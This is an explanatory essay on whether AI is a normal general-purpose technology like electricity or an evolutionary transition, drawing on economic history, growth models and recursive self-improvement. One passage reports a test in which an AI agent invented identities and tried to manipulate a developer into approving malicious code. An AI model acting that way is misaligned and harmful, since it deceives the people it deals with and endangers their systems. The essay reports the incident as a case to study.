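# AI as an evolutionary transition, and the claim that it is already smarter than people

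## The two claims and who makes them

Artificial intelligence (AI) means engineered systems that do work for which people need intelligence, from translating a letter to proving a theorem. Most of the current argument is about large language models, programs that learn statistical patterns from very large amounts of text and use them to produce text or computer code on request. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, and its rival Anthropic sell access to such models.

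Two claims about AI are often made together. The first is that AI is a different kind of event from earlier technologies, closer to the origin of complex cells or of humans than to electricity. The second is that AI systems already exceed people in many respects. These claims have different subjects and need different evidence, and plenty of serious writers hold one without the other. Still, it is easy to infer the first from the second, by reasoning that if machines are now smarter than people, their arrival must rank with the arrival of people.

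### What kind of event AI is

The first claim groups AI with a handful of turning points in the history of life, rather than with electricity, the car and the internet. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) reduces the matter to whether AI is "normal". Anyone who answers no needs a criterion that separates, for example, the origin of complex cells from electrification. A biologist and an economist will choose different criteria, so the claim comes in several versions. It is also partly a forecast, since most of AI's effects on the world have not happened yet. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) complain that speculative writers treat artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human breadth and ability, less as a technology than as a kind of alchemy.

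The word "evolutionary" makes all this harder to follow, because people use it for at least three different things.

*AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary*, a September 2025 essay from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, uses "evolutionary" to mean gradual, as a way of denying the first claim. The essay traces AI back through Alan Turing's work on algorithms in the 1930s, the mathematics of neural networks in the 1940s and the turn to statistical methods in the 1990s, and describes a long, steady development with no sudden break.

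To a biologist, "evolved" usually means produced by natural selection. That requires a population whose members vary, reproduce and pass on traits that affect how well they reproduce. Today's language models do not qualify. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, points out that developers retrain and update them, so improvements carry over into the next version without reproduction. He likens this to Lamarckian inheritance, the passing on of acquired traits, and calls it non-Darwinian. Looser usage is widespread. The Axios news report *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (August 2026) explains the "singularity" as the moment when machines begin to accelerate "their own evolution", which in practice means AI systems helping engineers build better AI systems.

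Other writers mean that AI is comparable in importance to a step in the history of life. This judgement tends to rely on the authority of a theory about something else. In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described a series of "major transitions in evolution", among them the origin of complex cells. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) explains, in a box on the theory, that biologists now use "major transition" to mean the emergence of a new population of evolutionary individuals, and that the framework is explicitly not a collection of innovations that somebody judged important.

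A change can fit one of these meanings but not another. Some cancers in dogs and Tasmanian devils spread from animal to animal as living cells, and Rainey counts them as new lineages under natural selection, yet few people would rank them with the origin of complex cells. Language has had enormous consequences for humans, but on Rainey's account it reshaped human evolution without creating a new evolutionary individual. He also places the great transitions among the changes that accumulate through incremental adaptation, so a slow build-up since the 1930s does not show that the outcome will be modest. ITIF's argument that AI will probably not match what electricity did for ordinary life does bear directly on the first claim.

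### How AI systems compare with people

The second claim is that existing AI systems are smarter than people in "many respects". This is much weaker than a claim of superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

The second claim, that AI is already smarter than people, is vague until somebody says which system, which people and which tasks. A program can write better code than most adults but worse code than a specialist, or beat every individual at some problem but lose to a team. Much of the disagreement about the claim comes from people assuming different comparisons. Most of the evidence comes from tests, and four terms appear in nearly every test report.

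A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. A model can be at the frontier in spring and well behind it by autumn, so when somebody reports that AI cannot do something, it is worth checking whether they tried a frontier model, and when.

An *agent* is an AI model run in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a program that executes code, to carry out a task over many steps. The model chooses an action, the software performs it, and the result goes back to the model as new input. This repeats until the task is done or something stops it. The same model can get very different things done when it runs as an agent than when it gives one answer to one question.

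A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The tasks might be exam questions with known answers or programming jobs that are checked automatically. A benchmark result bears on the second claim only if it comes with a human baseline, the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. Even then, the tasks may not represent the work that people care about well. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, make this criticism of the American bar exam in an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They say the exam emphasizes subject knowledge, which suits language models, over the skills that lawyers use with clients. They think that, in general, the easier a task is to score, the less it resembles professional work.

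A *harness* is the software around a model during a test. It sets which tools the model has, how much it can keep in memory and how many attempts it gets. The same model can do well in one harness and badly in another, much as a student's mark depends on whether the examiner allows notes and a calculator. A benchmark score therefore measures the model and harness together, so scores from different harnesses don't fairly compare two models.

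### What people are saying

Noah Smith's February 2026 essay *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* states the second claim bluntly. Smith writes that humankind has been the most intelligent thing on the planet for all of recorded history, and that this will stop being true within a couple of years. He adds that it "arguably is no longer true right now", a qualification the title omits.

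His reasons are that AI systems have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, solved open problems in mathematics, and earned top grades in graduate classes. He notes that most people can do none of these things. He doesn't think AI works the way a human mind does, but he considers this irrelevant, since an aeroplane outflies every bird without flapping its wings.

Smith also admits that there is "no single unarguable measure of intelligence", which weakens his argument more than he acknowledges. Height and speed have agreed units, so nobody disputes the claim about the aeroplane. Without a unit for intelligence, he relies on a list of tasks, and the results are mixed. He grants that people still do some cognitive tasks better, and that AI lacks long-term memory and cannot learn on the fly. He expects those gaps to close because of the money and computing power going into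 the field. He may well be right, but this is a prediction. He also compares AI with "most human beings" but draws a conclusion about humankind, which includes the mathematicians who set the Olympiad problems.

The heads of the AI companies talk more about an evolutionary transition than about whether AI is already smarter than people. Axios quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI saying in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind says people are "standing in the foothills of the singularity", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic speaks of "the AI exponential". Elon Musk makes both claims together: "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity."

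These remarks are hard to weigh because the speakers see systems that nobody outside their companies has used, but they also lead businesses whose investors are betting on this. They also disagree about where things stand, since being in the singularity is presumably different from being in its foothills. Axios reports that people still choose the research goals, validate the results and oversee the computing infrastructure, and that the industry has not reached full recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly helps to build more powerful successors with very little human guidance.

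Sceptics about the second claim often dispute the terms of the comparison. The Conversation's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, also from February 2026, starts from the view that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective. No scientist works alone, and groups can outperform even their most capable members, so a machine that beats one person at an exam has not beaten what people can do together. This is a good answer to the jump in Smith's essay. The article is less convincing where it describes AI systems as processing information in isolation and responding to prompts. Axios recounts an episode, disclosed by the UK's AI Security Institute in August 2026, in which an Anthropic agent in an unusually permissive security test invented identities and tried to manipulate a real software developer into approving malicious code. This was ugly social behaviour,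 and it is hard to describe as answering prompts in isolation.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the first claim. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they describe AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, and they expect its effects to be slow "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". They do not say that AI is smarter than people. They accept that it is far better than people at chess, but they suspect that few real-world tasks are much like chess.

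In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), the biologist Paul Rainey argues that people and their AI devices could become a single unit of natural selection if children inherited the contents of their parents' devices. His argument requires AI to learn from its user and respond, but not to outdo the user at anything. He notes that phones running fairly simple applications already influence whom people meet and how they look after their health, which is enough to affect survival and reproduction. He does not claim that the change has happened, and in his 2026 paper he calls the analysis of human–AI relations speculative. A press release about his work with the ecologist Michael Hochberg, carried by the German science news service idw, puts more emphasis on how societies and institutions shape the relationship than on the technology.

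### Why neither claim settles the other

Two claims are logically independent if all four combinations of yes and no are coherent. The table gives a holder for each.

| | AI systems already exceed people in many respects | They do not, or the argument does not need them to |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is a different kind of event** | Musk, quoted by Axios: AI is superhuman at many things and the singularity has begun | Rainey: people and quite simple AI devices could come to form a new evolutionary individual |
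| **AI is a technology like earlier ones** | Narayanan and Kapoor, in AI as Normal Technology: effects will be slow however capable AI becomes | ITIF: AI continues a long development in computing and still needs human oversight in nearly every complex field |

Two of the examples fit their positions only loosely. Narayanan and Kapoor allow for high capability without asserting that AI has overtaken people, so they show that the lower left position is coherent but don't quite hold it. Rainey's claim is about what could happen. The examples are still enough to show that the two claims are independent, because that requires only that a person could hold the combination without contradicting themselves.

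Independent claims can still be evidence for each other if a further premise connects them. Smith offers one in a story about his pet rabbit, which bit his finger by accident. If it had been a tiger, he would be dead, and he says this is why people mostly keep animals weaker than themselves. He concludes that with AI, everyone will be sleeping next to a tiger. But zoos do keep tigers, which are stronger than people and still can't get out. Smith can reply that people are able to cage tigers because they are more intelligent, and that they are about to lose that advantage. His argument then depends on intelligence determining who controls whom, and on AI systems being in a position to use theirs.

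Narayanan and Kapoor reject that premise. In AI as Normal Technology, they argue that many of the limits on what an AI system can do are, and should be, outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They could accept every benchmark result Smith cites and still disagree with him about what kind of event AI is.

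## AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity

When Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity, they put it in a category that economists defined thirty years earlier. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, proposed that a few key technologies drive whole eras of economic growth. They called these general-purpose technologies and gave three marks for recognising one:

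- *Pervasiveness*: many sectors of the economy use the technology as an input.
- *Improvement*: the technology has a lot of room to get better, and it becomes cheaper to use as it does.
- *Innovational complementarities*: progress in the technology makes research and development more productive in the sectors that use it.

Complementarity is the hardest criterion to meet. Electric motors met it because engineers in other industries could build new machines around better motors. Ballpoint pens became very cheap and spread to every office, but improving them never helped anyone design a better product.

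The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018), part of a regular American survey of science and engineering, lists steam engines, electricity and the internet as historical examples. The category is broad enough to also include the factory system and chemical engineering, and the technologies in it differ a good deal. Jovanovic and Rousseau's *General Purpose Technologies* (2005) compares American electrification, which they date from 1894 to 1930, with the information technology era that began in 1971. Electricity spread faster and more evenly across industries, while information technology fell in price much faster.

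| | Pervasiveness | Improvement | Complementarities |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Steam** | Drove factories, railways and ships | Engines came to need less coal for the same work | Made large mechanised factories and railways practical |
| **Electricity** | Spread fairly evenly across industries | Became cheaper, though more slowly than computing did later | Led to new factory layouts and household appliances |
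| **Internet** | Reaches nearly every sector | Went from dial-up to broadband as prices fell | Led to online shops, streaming and social media |
| **AI** | Has very many users, but early surveys found few hours of use at work | Is improving very quickly | Clear in software, less settled elsewhere |

AI is probably a general-purpose technology by this test. But passing doesn't show that AI is like electricity, because the test sets only minimum requirements. A machine able to do every job in the economy would also have all three marks, and it would not be much like an electric motor. The case for treating AI like electricity therefore has to rest on how such technologies spread and what they leave for people to do.

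### Why factories gained so little at first

In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David (1990) asked why measured productivity was growing disappointingly slowly when computers and other inventions were appearing everywhere. He found a precedent in electrification. Around 1900, nearly two decades after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They took roughly two more decades to reach half.

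In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned a steel shaft, and belts carried the motion from the shaft to every machine in the building. As the History News Network explains, owners built these factories on several floors around the engine. They put certain machines close to it for power, even if the product then had to travel back and forth. The drive belts all ran at the same speed.

When factories first adopted electricity, owners typically replaced the steam engine with electric power and kept the shafts and belts. Productivity barely improved. The big gains came after factories began to adopt "unit drive" in the 1920s, giving each machine its own small motor. Because wires now carried the power, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with its machines arranged in the order that production required. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*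 adds that workers, rather than the steam engine, could now set the pace. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, considered the energy savings less important than the extra output that industry got from the same capital and labour.

Owners had a sensible reason to wait. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes David as saying that their old plants were still serviceable and that replacing them was unprofitable. Those who did rebuild also had to learn how to run the new kind of factory, which required different hiring and training and much trial and error.

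Jovanovic and Rousseau found a similar lag in the computer era. Productivity growth slowed at the start of both the electricity and computer eras, and it slowed more in the computer era. But these are only two cases, and economists disagree about whether they belong together. In an earlier draft, Jovanovic and Rousseau note that Robert Gordon thought information technology did not measure up to electricity.

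How well the story applies to AI depends on which cause of the delay mattered most. A firm doesn't have to knock down a building to use a language model, so the cost of scrapping old plant should matter less. But it still has to reorganise work, which may take as long as it did in the 1920s. Unlike electric motors, AI can also help with the rebuilding. According to *AI #193*, a November 2026 issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, the network equipment maker Cisco plans to have a team of two people rewrite 98% of its legacy code within two years, though the team's leader had four weeks to show that the plan could work. Old code is like a serviceable steam plant, and if AI makes it cheap to replace, one of David's reasons for delay largely disappears.

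### The normal-technology argument

Narayanan and Kapoor build on this history in their April 2025 essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They restated the argument that September in a companion piece in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. It runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI advance goes through four stages before it changes society. Researchers invent a method, companies build applications on it, people and firms adopt the applications, and the use then diffuses as organisations, laws and habits adjust. The stages run at different speeds.
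2. Turning a method into a dependable application is slow wherever mistakes are costly, because developers have to learn from experience in the real world.
3. Diffusion can go no faster than people and organisations change, and safety rules slow it further where errors could do serious harm.
4. These limits lie outside the AI system, so making the system more capable does not remove them.
5. Therefore AI's large economic and social effects will take decades, even if the methods improve very quickly.

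In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the same work, Narayanan takes one example through the stages. Large language models are the method, and an AI code editor is the application. In early adoption, individuals create simple apps with the editor. The last stage is "extreme personalization", which presumably means that people have software made to order.

Chess and driving illustrate the point about applications. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better technology let them drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. This process took over two decades because the cars had to be safe enough for real roads in each round.

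Narayanan and Kapoor support the claim about safety with their earlier list of about 50 applications that predict what individuals will do, in areas such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Most of these still use statistical techniques that are decades old. They also describe a more complex tool, sold to hospitals by the health software company Epic, for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. Hospitals have good reason to be slow to adopt products like this. The Epic case is weaker evidence about language models, which a doctor can consult without waiting for the hospital to buy anything.

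The argument depends mostly on the claim that better AI will not remove the limits. Narayanan and Kapoor's best illustration is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though everybody can see the harm caused by not modernising it. The obstacle is institutional, so a more capable computer would not remove it.

The name "normal technology" has caused a lot of trouble. The two authors chose "normal" to oppose the idea of AI as a separate species beyond human control. They do not mean that AI is minor or predictable, and the keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) puts it on the scale of the industrial revolution. They admit that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. Watters (2026) objects to the label's rhetoric in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk on AI in education. A reviewer for the law journal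 Jotwell likes the label and expects even the misreadings to be constructive.

### What the adoption figures show

Headline figures on AI use seem to contradict the expectation that AI will spread slowly. By August 2024, less than two years after the first mass-market product was released, 40% of American adults had used generative AI. Personal computers had reached only 20% after three years.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that most of these people used it rarely. In the same survey, AI use took up between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours, which implies a labour productivity gain of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. They also point out that a PC was expensive, while a chatbot could be free. This correction is fair, but the top of that range is seven times the bottom, and a gain near the top would be quite large for such a new product.

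ChatGPT's user numbers give a similar impression. It reached 100 million users in about two months, and a widely shared chart shows it growing much faster than Instagram, Netflix and Spotify did. According to the companion essay, the chart stops there. A year later ChatGPT had apparently only doubled, to 200 million, which suggests that many people had signed up early out of curiosity. The comparison is also unfair because Spotify was invitation-only at first and Instagram was of little use until one's friends had joined. These numbers are not evidence about the agents of 2026, which do a different kind of work.

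Narayanan and Kapoor sum up their position as "deployment is not diffusion". A company can release a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, and most of them may not use it. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which spend longer working through a problem before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose one on any given day.

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 with a switch that picked the right model automatically, and use of thinking models rose dramatically. This is awkward for their argument. They present it as a company learning to build better products, and it was, but the low rate of use had seemed to reflect people's slowness to change their habits. The cause turned out to be a confusing menu, which the developer could fix in one release. Other limits that appear in adoption data may also come from product flaws that developers can fix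 quickly.

Medicine fits the argument better. A majority of American doctors reported using AI in an American Medical Association survey, but that included using it to type up dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

More recent evidence from large companies consists of opinions and anecdotes. In posts that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #193*, Samuel Hammond puts adoption among the Fortune 500 at about half, with very low spending. Dean Ball says he occasionally comes across Fortune 100 firms that do not use coding agents at all, though he works at OpenAI, which has an interest in investors believing that most of its market lies ahead. Ryan Petersen, who runs the freight company Flexport, says a large European logistics firm told him it could not use AI because of German works councils, which represent employees within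 a company. These accounts illustrate the organisational limits that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

AI may spread faster than electricity did. *After the ChatGPT Moment*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports that electricity took about four decades to reach 70% of American homes and the telephone about six. It also finds that diffusion times have been getting shorter overall, though not for the first 10% of households. Household figures cannot settle how long businesses will take, since owning a telephone is a much smaller change than rebuilding a factory, but they make it risky to assume that AI will need four decades because electricity did.

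Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. They say instant deployment has probably made diffusion slightly faster, and that it feels much faster because people now have to decide about each new use of AI as soon as they hear of it. Internet users in the 1990s had years to get used to the idea of going online while prices fell. The evidence above supports their view that access to AI is a poor guide to how much work it does, but gives much less support to their claim that diffusion will take decades.

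### If machines take over thinking as well

Even if AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, many critics would still deny that it is the same kind of technology. Steam engines and electric motors replaced muscle, and people moved into work that needed judgement. If machines can do that work too, it is hard to see what work people would move into next.

*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the name. Its author reads Narayanan as expecting gradual progress over the next few decades to something very like AGI, able to substitute for people in much of what they do. The author says that anyone who expects this should not call it normal.

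*AI is Not Normal Technology* agrees that the labour market will probably still be recognisable in 2035, but calls it a non sequitur to go from "impacts arrive gradually" to "this is continuous with past technologies". This seems right, because how fast a change comes is a separate question from what kind of change it is, and the adoption figures are evidence only about speed.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that when a task is automated, it becomes cheap, and people turn to tasks that machines don't yet do, including some that nobody has thought of. Before the industrial revolution most jobs were manual labour, and somebody from that time might not recognise what a modern factory employee does as work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking that they do it. They give the example of long-distance truck drivers, who would still have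 to inspect the vehicle, keep the cargo at the right temperature, talk to customers and deal with paperwork if motorway driving were automated.

The weak point in this argument is the assumption that machines won't yet be able to do the new jobs. In the past, people got new jobs because machines were bad at them. An AI system that learned new work as quickly as people do could compete for those jobs from the first day, including the job of checking other AI systems. The paper argues that businesses will keep people in charge because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. That is a good reason as long as the mistakes human supervisors catch would cost more than employing the supervisors.

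Their deeper reply is that AI should be compared with people who have AI to help them. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than that combination, except in chess, where a human partner can do little better than follow the machine's advice. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In both areas, they believe skilled people already come close to the "irreducible error", the part of the outcome that nobody could predict or control.

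Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, finds this implausible. He sees no reason why human forecasting should be near any limit, because evolution on the African savannah did not select people for accurate forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that they never meant unaided biological ability. They count training, data and tools as part of human ability, which rises as the tools improve. This answers Alexander's objection but makes the claim harder to test. If people may use any AI they like, they can always at least match the AI by copying its answer, so the predictions are interesting only because they limit people to simple tools.

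### What would count against the view

A record on a benchmark would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis, which concerns what happens once AI leaves the laboratory. They say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of it. The thesis is also partly a recommendation about how to treat AI, and no observation can refute a recommendation. But observations could show that its prediction of slow change is wrong.

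The comparison with electricity would be hard to defend if AI took over a large share of working hours across ordinary businesses within a few years and productivity rose at the same time. The evidence should come from outside the software industry, where people adopt new tools readily and can check much of the output automatically. Rapid adoption in safety-critical work would be even stronger evidence. If hospitals or courts began handing over decisions to new models within a year or two of release, and continued because the results were good, then caution and regulation would not be slowing adoption as the argument requires.

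Economists could test the claim that people will always find other work by looking at data on new occupations. They could check whether AI systems do most of the tasks in these occupations from the start, and whether the number of people supervising AI shrinks as the systems improve. Either finding would suggest that the comparison with electricity fails on this point, the most important one, even if the change took forty years.

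The forecasting prediction is the easiest to check. Researchers could give a leading AI system and a team of trained forecasters the same few hundred geopolitical questions, allow the team only simple software, and see whether the system is clearly more accurate. Persuasion is harder to test because participants must have something to lose. Narayanan and Kapoor are unimpressed by tests in which people give a £20 bonus to charity, since people often donate anyway.

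One condition on the thesis comes from Narayanan and Kapoor themselves. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis on the Second Thoughts blog, traces much of their disagreement with *AI 2027* to where progress happens. In *AI 2027*, a company develops superintelligence largely inside its own laboratory, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to depend on releasing products and learning from how they are used. AI that automated AI research would make the laboratory account more plausible. In September 2025, they maintained that such automation would not remove the limits outside the laboratory, but added in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if it happens. By July 2026, Narayanan was saying that the framework holds "unless and until" there is some such discontinuity. That possibility is no longer remote. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*,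 reports a very uncertain estimate, commissioned by Anthropic from the evaluation group METR, that the company's models improved about twice as fast last year as before, mostly thanks to AI assistance.

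## AI as a change in the rate of economic growth

According to Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, output per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. Electricity, cars and computers all spread during that time. They may have kept growth from slowing, but none of them raised it to 20% a year.

This suggests that AI would count as a different kind of event only if the economy started growing much faster and kept doing so. Similarly, *transformative AI* means AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition is only about effects, so a system could be transformative even if people were still better at many things, and a brilliant one might not be if nobody found much use for it. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, also discusses "explosive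 growth", meaning growth in world output of more than 30% a year. At 30%, the world economy would double in a little over two and a half years.

### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson sees economic history as a series of growth modes, long periods in which the world economy doubles at a roughly steady rate. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) fitted curves to an estimate of world output over two million years. Three modes described it well: hunting (or foraging), farming and industry. Each multiplied world output by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than the one before.

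*Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998) puts the economy's doubling time in the industrial mode at about 15 years. Multiplying by a hundred for each earlier mode gives very roughly 1,500 years for farming and 150,000 years for foraging.

If the same pattern holds, the economy will grow a few hundredfold before the next mode starts. That takes about eight doublings, or 120 years at 15 years each, and in 1998 Hanson estimated that the present mode had already lasted about a century. He thought the economy might switch within 50 years to a mode with a doubling time between one month and four years. In the 2000 paper he put the switch within a century and the new doubling time in days, but said the evidence suggested this only "weakly".

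This pattern does not show that AI would be the cause. Hanson dealt with AI in a separate model, which a commenter on his blog, Overcoming Bias, quotes. In that model, world output grows by 4.3% a year without machine intelligence and by 45% with it, doubling every 18 months. The commenter had long been suspicious of the growth modes because "within a century or so" is a weak prediction, which growth taking off in 2130 would confirm only after most of Hanson's readers had died.

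The ancient data are a more serious problem. In an earlier draft, Hanson explains that he started from a series by the economist Brad DeLong, who had joined standard figures for world output to older figures for population. Hanson then adjusted it to match newer estimates of prehistoric population. There are no economic records from the Stone Age, so for most of the two million years the output curve is largely a guess about how many people were alive. David Roodman, who fits his own curve to long-run output in Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, expects readers to wonder how anyone could know the population of 5000 BCE, let alone its output.

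Even perfect data might not show separate modes. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* treats it as undisputed that growth has been dramatically faster since the industrial revolution than before, but continuous acceleration could have produced this without a new mode. Hanson also has only two changes of mode to generalise from, and they differ. In his fit, farming replaced hunting, whereas industry complemented farming, which made the industrial revolution a smoother transition.

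The growth modes are therefore a weak basis for a forecast. They do show that growth of a few per cent a year is recent and could change again, but any argument that AI will change it needs a mechanism.

### Good's argument as an equation

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, since designing machines is an intellectual activity. That machine could then design a better one still. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes his conclusion that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion", but objects to "unquestionably" because each improvement might be harder to find than the last.

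Good's idea requires the improvements from one round to increase the capacity to make improvements in the next. It does not require a program that rewrites its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a loop that can run through human researchers, AI agents, automated tests and data centres. AI can do a growing share of the research without the improvements building on each other in this way.

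A simple equation makes the disagreement precise:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves. The constant k sets the starting pace. The exponent p describes how the speed depends on A. If A rises by 1%, the speed rises by about p%.

Let A start at 1, with k at 0.1 a year, so that technology initially improves by 10% a year whatever the value of p. The equation then has these solutions:

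- For p = 0.8, A = (1 + 0.02t)^5
- For p = 1, A = e^(0.1t)
- For p = 1.2, A = 1/(1 − 0.02t)^5

| Year | p = 0.8 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 25 | 7.6 | 12 | 32 |
| 40 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 50 | 32 | 148 | No finite value |

With p at 0.8, annual growth slows from 10% to 5% over the 50 years. With p at 1, it stays at 10%. With p at 1.2, it reaches 50% by year 40 and then rises without limit as year 50 approaches, because the denominator shrinks to zero that year. No real technology can become infinitely good, so something would have to bring p down before then.

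Whether Good was right depends on p, since his explosion requires p to be above 1. The values in the three columns are close together after ten years, so someone who measured A with an imprecise index over a short period would find it hard to tell which column applied.

Existing knowledge raises p by helping researchers make new discoveries, but researchers also tend to make the easy discoveries first, which lowers p. Cunningham and colleagues report that the second effect is stronger in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, leaving p well below 1. Growth has continued in these industries because firms kept adding researchers.

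AI could add another term. When the equation describes AI research, A is the efficiency of the algorithms, meaning how little computing power developers need to reach a given capability. Better algorithms give more capable models, which help find further improvements. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the strengths of those two steps and add the product to the ordinary effect of existing knowledge to get p. For example, with invented numbers, if the ordinary effect is 0.5 and AI's help adds 0.3, then p is 0.8 and progress gradually slows. If AI's help adds 0.7, then p is 1.2 and progress speeds up.

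A similar loop could run through the whole economy. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, describes this loop in standard growth models. Once machines can replace workers very effectively, a shortage of workers no longer holds back growth, and more machines produce more output, which pays for more machines. Cunningham and colleagues trace the economic literature on the subject to a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who derived the conditions under which automation could make growth accelerate or even explode.

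*The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls such forecasts a trivial consequence of the models. Once labour drops out of the model, the path of growth depends on a single exponent. If the exponent is slightly below 1, diminishing returns eventually slow growth, and if it is above 1, output accelerates towards infinity. The criticism is fair to anyone who treats the model's result as a discovery. But it doesn't show that the exponent is below 1, and steady growth is also a fragile result, because with fixed inputs it requires an exponent of exactly 1.

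A value of p below 1 would rule out an explosion in Good's sense, but people sometimes exaggerate how much difference that would make to those living through it. If k were 1 a year instead of 0.1, everything in the table would happen ten times as fast. Technology would then improve 32-fold in five years, even with p at 0.8.

### Bottlenecks

The main objection to Good is that some parts of research will not speed up. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI can speed up the work that fills 90 of them. If AI does that work ten times faster, the project takes 19 days, so it is about five times faster overall. Even if AI does that work instantly, the other ten days remain, so the total speed-up can never exceed ten times.

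Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic has run into it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. As Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more of the code, the time people needed to review it became the constraint.

With a permanent bottleneck of this kind, AI can raise k in the equation at most tenfold. As the speed-up nears this limit, further improvements in AI add almost nothing, and p falls back towards its value without AI. The result is a burst of progress, possibly a very large one. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic sees itself on a path where people keep control of the direction and companies of 100 could do the work of 10,000 or more.

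The 10% in the example may not stay fixed, though. AI systems could also take over code review, which would raise the limit. Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* lists the specialists whose work an AI system would have to automate before it could build its own successor, including systems engineers, safety teams and people who find new training data. Mint doubts that all of these jobs are equally easy to automate. The objection holds as long as at least one necessary job has not been automated.

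Computing power may be the harder limit to overcome. A model can propose a thousand changes to a training method in an afternoon, but testing them takes computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If every experiment needs a fixed amount of computing, adding AI researchers will soon only add to the queue of experiments waiting to run.

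*Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* replies that some gains come from getting more out of existing models, which mostly requires clever people to think of new techniques. Abundant AI labour could speed up that work without a matching increase in computing power. Two economists have tried to estimate how well research labour can substitute for computing power in experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

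Computing power may also matter because many past improvements in algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones. If AI researchers found a hundred such improvements next month, developers might have to wait for bigger data centres before benefiting from them. Cunningham and colleagues also consider whether AI might speed up only some of the necessary algorithms. Progress on those would be rapid until the neglected ones accounted for most of the remaining cost, and would then stall.

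### What Anthropic's figures show

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is accelerating AI research, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. Most of the available evidence comes from Anthropic itself.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of Claude's part in its research and development. The index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, which Raj describes in *AI is now building AI*. The scale runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL3 the AI does large chunks of the work under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and nothing had reached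 AL5.

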